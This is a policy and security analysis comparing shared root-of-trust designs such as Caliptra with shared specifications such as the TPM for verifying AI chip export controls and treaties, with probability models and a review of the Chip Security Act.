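Farmers who plant a single crop variety can lose the whole harvest to one disease. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, applied this reasoning to Microsoft, whose operating system ran on most of the world's computers. They argued that its near-monopoly made any flaw more dangerous because one attack could disrupt critical infrastructure everywhere. *The Cost of Principle* (2003) quotes their conclusion: "The goal must be to break the monoculture." According to *Monopolies and security*, their proposed remedies included making Microsoft offer Office on Linux and other operating systems.

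The report caused an immediate dispute, and Geer lost his job over it. Datamation described its publisher, a trade group, as often considered an "adversary" of Microsoft. That is a reason to check the report's claims carefully, but it doesn't refute them.

A more substantial objection is that breaking up a monoculture may achieve little. If two operating systems each have half the market, a flaw in one still affects half of all computers, and companies that use both must maintain and repair two systems. An attacker who needs a way into only one machine on a network can also use a flaw in either system.

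A vendor can also create some diversity within a single product. Microsoft announced in 2006 that Windows Vista would scramble parts of its code differently on different machines, so that an attack on one would often fail on another. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Geer felt vindicated by this direction but thought the monoculture risk was unchanged.

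Each Caliptra chip's unique secret provides some diversity of this kind, but it doesn't help if every chip's boot ROM omits the same check. Scrambling memory wouldn't help either, because the attacker would be using the chip's ordinary commands.

### A model for five vendors

The earlier two-vendor example extends to N vendors with both shared and separate flaws. A vendor is "exposed" if an attacker can forge its chips' reports, as in that example. Let c be the chance of a shared flaw that exposes every vendor, and let r be each vendor's chance of a separate flaw that exposes only that vendor.

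For every vendor to be safe, there must be no shared flaw, which has probability 1 − c, and none of the N vendors can have a separate flaw, which has probability (1 − r)ᴺ. Therefore

P(at least one exposed) = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − r)ᴺ

All the vendors are exposed if there is a shared flaw or, failing that, if each has a separate flaw:

P(all exposed) = c + (1 − c)rᴺ

The following results are for five vendors. The values of c and r are illustrative, not estimates for real products.

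| Arrangement | c | r | Average share of vendors exposed | At least one exposed | All exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully separate designs | 0 | 0.20 | 20% | 67% | 0.03% |
| Separate products with some copied code | 0.05 | 0.15 | 19% | 58% | 5% |
| Shared design with integration errors | 0.05 | 0.05 | 10% | 26% | 5% |
| Single weak shared design | 0.20 | 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Fully separate designs and the weak shared design expose the same share of vendors on average. But separate designs usually expose one vendor or none, while the weak shared design exposes either every vendor or none.

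The "at least one" column matters if one exposed vendor is enough to defeat a rule, as it can be for an export-control agency. Separate designs do worst here because they give an attacker five chances to find a weak one. A shared design with no integration errors would do better unless its own chance of a flaw was above 67%. The weak shared design does best in this column, but when it fails, the agency has no sound vendor left.

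If a rule needs only one vendor's reports to be sound, the "all exposed" column matters. Two states might be in this position if they could move the most sensitive work to chips from an unaffected vendor. Separate designs do far better in this column. To match them, a shared design would need a chance of failure below 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,000, which is implausible for hardware and firmware this complex.

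Copying some code is a poor compromise in this example. Compared with fully separate designs, it lowers the chance that at least one vendor is exposed only from 67% to 58%, but makes total failure more than 150 times as likely. Many TPMs roughly fit this case, although their vendors don't all copy the same parts.

The shared design with integration errors has the same c as the products with copied code, so its advantage comes entirely from its lower r. A lower r is reasonable if connecting a finished design correctly is easier than creating one. But if integrators made serious mistakes as often as vendors with their own designs, the advantage would disappear. There isn't enough public data on finished Caliptra chips to tell which is true.

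The 0.03% figure for separate designs is also too optimistic because it assumes that separate flaws are independent. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that somebody invents a powerful new attack technique while the chips are in service. If that happens, each vendor has a 50% chance of exposure, and otherwise each has a 10% chance. Each vendor's overall chance is still 20%, but the chance that all five are exposed rises to 0.8%, about 24 times the original figure. The chance that at least one is exposed falls to 55% because failures now tend to happen together.

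Nobody can measure such small probabilities reliably. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high. For chips, the only data come from a few vendors and a short list of known flaws. The ranking of the four arrangements is therefore more useful than the percentages, though the ranking also depends on c and r.

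### What the model leaves out

The model counts the vendors affected by a flaw, not the chips. If one vendor makes 80% of the fleet, there is a 20% chance that at least 80% of the chips are exposed, even with fully separate designs. Nvidia's dominance of AI chips makes this a serious limitation, because four small competitors with sound designs can't quickly replace the chips that most data centres use.

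The model counts each vendor as either exposed or safe, whether a flaw crashes a chip, reveals one key or lets an attacker forge every report. It also counts a shared flaw as exploitable in every vendor's chips, but the Caliptra ROM flaw of 2026 is exploitable only in chips with certain memory connections. If a shared flaw had an independent 50% chance of being exploitable in each vendor's chips, the chance of total failure for the shared design with integration errors would fall from 5% to about 0.2%.

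The exposure a flaw causes depends partly on how long it takes to repair. Suppose a shared firmware flaw exposes five vendors for one month, while a separate flaw exposes one vendor for ten months because its update has to pass through several companies. The separate flaw then causes twice as many vendor-months of exposure. But a shared flaw in a boot ROM may last as long as the chips do.

Breaking five separate designs takes more work than breaking one, although a technique developed for the first may make the others easier. A shared design also offers attackers a bigger reward, so they will probably put more effort into breaking it. The value of c therefore depends partly on how many vendors adopt the design, and it may rise as more do.

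Some attacks also require work on every chip. The voltage attack on AMD's firmware TPMs took two to three hours for each new machine. If each accelerator must prove a different identity to the verifier, an operator who had to repeat a similar attack on 10,000 of them would need 20,000 to 30,000 hours of skilled work. A software flaw that the operator can exploit with a script doesn't require skilled work on each chip, even though both kinds of flaw have the same probability in the model.

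## Which model serves AI chip governance better

How hard a rule is for an operator to evade depends on what the rule requires of the chip. Some proposals need only an occasional report of the chip's location, while others would have a second processor supervise everything the accelerator computes.

### What the proposals require of the hardware

O'Gara and colleagues discuss four mechanisms. A more ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), is for one device that could support all four.

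| Proposal | What the hardware does | What an evader could do |
|---|---|---|
| Workload report | Signs a statement about the computation in a training run | Steal the signing key, or falsify the count before the chip signs it |
| Cluster check | Identifies neighbouring chips and encrypts traffic with them | Steal the keys, or connect the chips by another route |
| Location check | Signs a reply to a server at a known place | Steal the key and reply from a permitted country |
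| Licence | Runs only with a valid permission | Make the chip skip the check |
| flexHEG | Monitors all data entering and leaving the accelerator, and can enforce rules | Open the enclosure without setting off its alarm, or exploit a flaw in the monitoring processor |

A location check shows how much depends on the root of trust. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the distance to the chip is at most

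d = c · t / 2

where c is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. A slow reply shows very little, because anyone can add a delay. More importantly, the calculation locates whatever holds the key, which may not be the chip. Someone who extracts the key can leave it on a cheap computer near the landmark and ship the accelerator to another continent.

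Someone can evade a licence without stealing any secret if they can make the chip skip a signature check, which is what the voltage attack did to AMD's boot ROM. A root of trust can therefore protect its keys very well and still fail to enforce licences.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" between it and the outside world. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its keys and can also permanently disable the chip. The guarantee processor could stop the chip from working unless the owner installs an update every few months. Caliptra does much less. It attests to code and doesn't itself limit computation, but it could prove which code a guarantee processor is running.

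The flexHEG proposal calls for a fully open-source, auditable device, ideally with a standardized guarantee processor, because rival states would have to trust it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists 25 requirements, including no back doors, verification by third parties and compatibility with different types of accelerator. Spreading the mechanism throughout an accelerator would make it harder to disable, but also harder to audit and to move to another company's chip. The paper suggests a possible solution, a separate block with public source code, which would fit into a chip in roughly the same way as Caliptra.

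*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that states could check the device's firmware and circuit logic even if somebody else designed them. But states may need to develop tamper protection together, because it is much harder to verify formally and existing products may not be good enough. Joint design would thus matter most for physical protection, which Caliptra leaves to each integrator.

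O'Gara and colleagues' position is closer to the shared-specification model. They expect chip designs and networks to keep differing, and want mechanisms that can adapt to those differences.

Researchers also disagree about how much new hardware is necessary. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), many AI chips can already sign statements securely, but nobody knows how well they resist a determined attacker, so new chips may be necessary, which the paper estimates would take one to three years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers Nvidia's H100 the most relevant existing product, but says attestation on AI accelerators still needs research before governments can rely on it.

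### What the Chip Security Act would require

The most relevant US bill is the Chip Security Act, which was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Neither, as Eastland describes them, sets requirements for a chip's root of trust.

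Congress had not yet released the final text, but people familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the bills had changed little. A version from June, in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them. Several mechanisms would qualify:

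- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site
- regular statements from a US-headquartered company, or another that the Commerce Department considers reliable, that it still has all its chips
- location checks using a trusted landmark server and secure software or firmware
- any other method that the department decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

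The bill therefore prescribes a function rather than a specification or a design. The long title of the original bill, the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), directed the Commerce Department to "issue standards", and the department could still put a technical specification in its regulations. But the June text also lets it set different requirements for different regions and companies. This sensibly matches the cost to the risk of smuggling, but it also means that two chips can both comply when the evidence for one is a company's statement and for the other a signature from its hardware.

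The first regulations are unlikely to require a new root of trust. The June text states that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch, or a location mechanism that needs physical hardware changes. The department keeps any powers it has under other laws, but the text points towards software and firmware that vendors can add to existing chips. A location check added this way would be only as secure as the chip's existing root of trust.

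Within two years of the bill becoming law, the department would have to assess methods of preventing tampering and estimate what it would cost to defeat them on a large scale. It could then require improved mechanisms up to two years later. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that this adds up to about four years. If the bill became law in December 2026, these requirements could arrive as late as December 2030.

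That is slow for a regulator but fairly quick for hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a mechanism to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years and older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. A vendor that needs the full four years would have to start now to be ready by the end of 2030.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. It has since announced that specialised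 AI cloud companies outside the US must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for US government audits. If the Commerce Department accepted this software, every other vendor could offer its own system, and those systems could have even less in common than TPMs do.

### The case for a shared design

The argument for requiring something like Caliptra has four premises:

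1. Buyers who want to evade a rule will choose the vendor whose chips are easiest to cheat with.
2. Vendors that design their own roots of trust produce chips of unequal strength.
3. Common code raises the minimum.
4. Rival states can inspect a common open design.

There is good evidence that buyers evade chip controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that restricted buyers turn to smuggling, uncontrolled chips and cloud services, and describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. But these smugglers wanted powerful chips, not insecure ones, and had no location check to avoid. Evaders will want a chip with a weak root of trust only if it is also a useful accelerator. As long as Nvidia's chips are much more useful than most alternatives, the security of Nvidia's root of trust probably matters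 more than that of a small competitor's.

An evader may also prefer a chip with no root of trust. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists stockpiling older chips and manufacturing new ones in secret as ways around an agreement. A shared design can't address either.

The TPM tests support the premise that separate products vary, but they don't show how much AI accelerators differ. Nvidia and Google can spend more on security than a maker of inexpensive TPMs, so their accelerators could differ less than TPMs do. Caliptra chips would vary too, mainly in their physical protection.

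The most important of the four claims is that common code raises the minimum level of security, which is true only if that code is better than what the weakest vendor would have written. That is likely if the vendor has never built a root of trust, but less likely if it has spent ten years improving its own. Requiring such an experienced vendor to use a shared design could make its chips worse.

In the two-vendor example from the beginning, separate designs gave vendor A's chips a 2% chance of failure and vendor B's 10%, while the good shared design gave both 5%. Suppose that A now makes 80% of the chips. On average, separate designs expose 3.6% of the fleet (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%), and the shared design exposes 5%. An export-control agency might still accept the shared design because it halves the risk at the weaker vendor, which smugglers can choose. A regulator checking that most of a country's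 computation is accounted for might prefer the lower average exposure of separate designs.

Shared code also means that one flaw may expose every vendor's chips. Supporters can answer that one firmware fix serves every vendor and that vendors can let a new ROM mature before using it, but neither helps with a ROM flaw found three years after the chips enter use.

AI chip governance differs from ordinary security mainly in its premise that rival states are involved. Chinese and American inspectors have little reason to believe certificates from each other's countries for secret designs, but both can read public RTL. They would still have to establish that the factory built the design they read.

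Another difficulty is that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia decide on major technical changes to Caliptra, although its licence allows a Chinese company to use the code. A state that found a flaw could report it but couldn't make the project fix it. It could fix its own copy, but then the two sides would no longer have the same design.

Openness doesn't require a shared design. Nvidia could publish the RTL and firmware of its existing root of trust, though inspectors would have to review each vendor's design separately.

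### The case for a shared specification

Supporters of a shared specification argue that vendors can keep their existing designs, that different vendors' chips fail together less often, and that each state can use its own algorithms.

Keeping existing designs saves years, because a rule could begin with chips that already sign reports. Much of the common interface also exists already. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes the Internet standards body's attestation architecture as a way to make reports work across different kinds of hardware. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) cites the Entity Attestation Token, a 2025 standard for the reports, and Veraison, a set of open-source programs for checking them. A regulator could require this format from every vendor without any change to the silicon.

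The drawback is that vendors also keep their existing weaknesses. An old boot ROM with a flawed check would remain in production, and outsiders would still be unable to inspect a closed design.

The claim about joint failure is broadly correct, although copied code and attack techniques that work on several products weaken it. It also matters less for export controls than for a treaty that could continue with reports from the unaffected vendors.

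China is a good test of the claim about algorithms. Its counterpart to the TPM, the Trusted Cryptography Module, uses Chinese algorithms: SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encryption. The TPM 2.0 specification has identifiers for all three, so a vendor can build a TPM that uses them. China nevertheless kept its own standard and revised it in 2022 as GB/T 29829-2022, whose English title includes the phrase "functionality and interface specification".

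This partly supports the claim. A specification can accommodate a state's own algorithms much more easily than a finished circuit can. Caliptra's RTL implements particular signature algorithms, so a Chinese integrator that had to use SM2 would need to change the RTL, which would break the "as-is" rule. Somebody would then have to review the new circuit and test it for leaks.

But allowing SM2 in the TPM specification wasn't enough to bring China into a single standard. Even if it had been, the main problem of verification between rivals would have remained. An American verifier can easily write a program that checks SM2 signatures, because the method is public. But it lacks evidence that a chip made in China keeps its key secret from the Chinese government, and a Chinese verifier has the same problem with an American chip. Separate national modules therefore let each state trust its own hardware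 but do little to help it trust the other's.

### When the owner is the attacker

All these arguments depend on how threats are ranked. The usual ranking comes from data centres whose owners want to keep intruders out, but under rules governing AI chips, the owner may be the one trying to defeat the root of trust.

| Threat | Ordinary data centre | Chip rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw that software can exploit | Usually the main worry | Still serious, because the owner can run the attack on every chip with a script |
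| Voltage attacks and side channels | Minor, since an outsider rarely gets near the chips | Serious, because the owner has time, privacy and spare chips to practise on |
| Old firmware | A mistake that harms the owner | Possibly deliberate, because the owner wants to keep a flaw |
| False measurements from the rest of the chip | Possible after an intrusion | Possible whenever the owner controls the code that supplies them |

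Good software removes only some of these threats. Error-free TPM software wouldn't have stopped the voltage attack on AMD's firmware TPM, which took about $195 of equipment and a few hours per machine.

A simple formula helps to compare attacks. If an attack costs F to develop and m to carry out on each chip, then for n chips

cost per chip = F/n + m

Suppose F is $2 million and m is $500. An evader with 20 chips pays $100,500 per chip, which is probably more than the chip is worth, while an evader with 20,000 chips pays only $600 per chip.

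The number of chips an evader must compromise depends on the rule. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, breaking an agreement about AI development would require compromising many chips, while breaking one about deployment or fine-tuning would require only a few. The development cost F matters most when a few chips are enough. For a large training run, m matters most because the evader can spread F over thousands of chips.

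A shared design mainly affects F. Good common code makes the first attack more expensive to develop, but attackers can then reuse much of that work against every vendor's chips. The cost m depends more on the package, the sensors and whether each chip has its own keys, and the integrator is responsible for most of these.

The cost of the known physical attacks would not have stopped the smugglers Gomes describes. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, $160 million buys about 5,300 chips. If attacking each chip took three hours at $100 an hour, it would add 1% to the price. Nobody has publicly shown such an attack on these accelerators, but a chip rule would still need either protection that raises m by far more than the cost of a few hours of labour, or a good chance of catching evaders.

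Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who want to avoid being caught, from overt ones, who don't mind being caught. To deter covert cheating, it is enough that an inspector can see signs of tampering afterwards. A guarantee about future use also has to withstand an owner who openly breaks the device, so the chip must disable itself before the owner can get past the protection. Neither the TPM specification nor Caliptra requires an enclosure that shows signs of tampering or one that disables the chip.

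Seals and cameras can matter as much as the choice between a shared design and a shared specification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five years, using tamper-evident seals or packaging, video surveillance and possibly remote attestation. It adds that these measures only detect tampering, so someone has to act on what they reveal.

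Inspections also catch an evader who leaves a stolen key near a landmark and ships the chip abroad, because the evader has no chip to show. Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't say that they must be unannounced. This objection matters because an owner who knows the date may be able to bring the chips back or borrow others, although checking each chip's identity would make borrowing harder.

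Updates are another weakness, because an owner who wants to keep a flaw can choose not to install the fix. Unless the chip stops working without regular updates, as flexHEG devices could, a verifier can only reject reports from old firmware and treat the chip as unaccounted for. That fails if the flaw also lets the owner forge the version number, which is why flaws in the earliest stages of boot are so damaging.

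### Four arrangements compared

"TPM or Caliptra" is too narrow a choice for a regulator, which can also decide what tests to require and how many designs to accept. These are four realistic arrangements:

| | Specification with certification | Specification with compulsory leakage and fault tests | Shared RTL with tests of each chip | Two independent open designs with one interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
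| Minimum level | Uncertain: certified TPMs have leaked keys | Higher against known attacks | High if the design is mature | Depends on the weaker design |
| Spread | Wide | Narrower for whatever the tests cover | Small in logic, larger in physical protection | Differences between the two designs, plus physical ones |
| Joint failure | Unlikely, unless vendors copy code | Unlikely, especially from known attacks | Most likely of the four | Less likely than with one shared design |
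| Inspection | Laboratories see the design, and outsiders see a certificate | Outsiders can also see test results, if the regulator publishes them | Anyone can read the source, and laboratories test the chips | As with shared RTL, but with two designs to review |
| Repair | Each vendor fixes its own product and renews the certificate | Each vendor fixes its own product and may need new tests | One firmware fix for all vendors, but none for ROMs in finished chips | One firmware fix per design, and new chips can switch designs |
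| Main cost | Weak evidence for anyone outside the laboratory | Laboratory time for every chip and revision | Years of redesign, and the risk of one flaw in every vendor's chips | Developing and reviewing two complete designs |

Certification alone is the cheapest option for a regulator to adopt because the laboratories and rules already exist. It is also the weakest protection against tampering by a chip's owner, because some certificates require almost no physical protection. The regulator would also have to trust a laboratory that the vendor paid.

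Compulsory tests would fix part of this. The regulator would specify the attacks, the laboratory's equipment and time, and the pass criteria. The laboratory would test finished chips that it bought or chose at random. Its tests would include trying to disturb the boot process with voltage drops and to recover keys from power use. The regulator could publish the results without publishing the vendor's design. But such tests can miss a leak, as EUCLEAK showed.

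Testing would be affordable because there are few kinds of AI accelerator. If five vendors each released two designs a year, and each design needed 35 person-days, the allowance in one existing certification scheme, testing would take 350 person-days a year, which is less than the work of two full-time specialists. Even if accelerators took ten times as long, the cost would be small compared with the value of the chips. Delays would worry vendors more, because a failed test could hold up a product or require a new set of photomasks.

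This arrangement also fits the Chip Security Act best. The Commerce Department could begin with existing chips, accept different designs and use the test results to estimate what large-scale tampering would cost. It would not have to choose a single root of trust for the industry while no accelerator is publicly known to contain Caliptra.

Shared RTL with tests of each chip is better on minimum level, spread and inspection once the design is mature. A small vendor, for example, doesn't have to design its own key handling. The tests are essential because a rule that required Caliptra but relied on vendors' statements of conformance would result in chips with the same logic but unknown physical protection, which is a poor defence against the chips' owners.

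I expect adding physical tests to improve assurance more than replacing separate designs with a shared one, at least for the next few years. The tests cover what owners can do to a chip they possess, and a regulator can apply them without waiting for new chips.

Two open designs would suit a treaty better than one, because losing every report at once could end the treaty. Chips with either design would produce reports in the same format, so one verifier could check both. OpenTitan shows that a second open design is possible, although its developers built it as a separate chip and Caliptra reuses some of its circuits. Two designs that share circuits, standards or engineers would be more likely to fail together than two independent designs.

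A regulator could have some vendors use one design and the rest use the other, or it could require both designs in every chip. If each design has an independent 5% chance of failure, the first approach has a 9.75% chance that at least one design fails, and an evader can then look for chips with the broken design. If every chip contains both designs and the verifier requires both signatures, reports become forgeable only if both designs fail, which has a 0.25% chance.

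The extra circuit would be small. Caliptra's 1.64 million gates are about 6.6 million transistors at four per gate, not counting memory, while an H100 has 80 billion. The engineering and review would cost far more than the silicon. The 0.25% figure is optimistic because both blocks would share a power supply and an integrator. If the accelerator's firmware gave both blocks the same false measurement, both would sign it.

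Under a treaty between the United States and China, each state could supply one of the two blocks, with its own algorithms. Neither would have to rely on the other's block to prevent forgery, since a false report would need both signatures. Each would still have to check that the other's block couldn't leak data or shut the chip down, so both designs would have to be open to inspection. The two states would also have to agree on the enclosure, the power supply and the code that measures the accelerator's firmware, because a second signature can't make up for a weakness in any of these.
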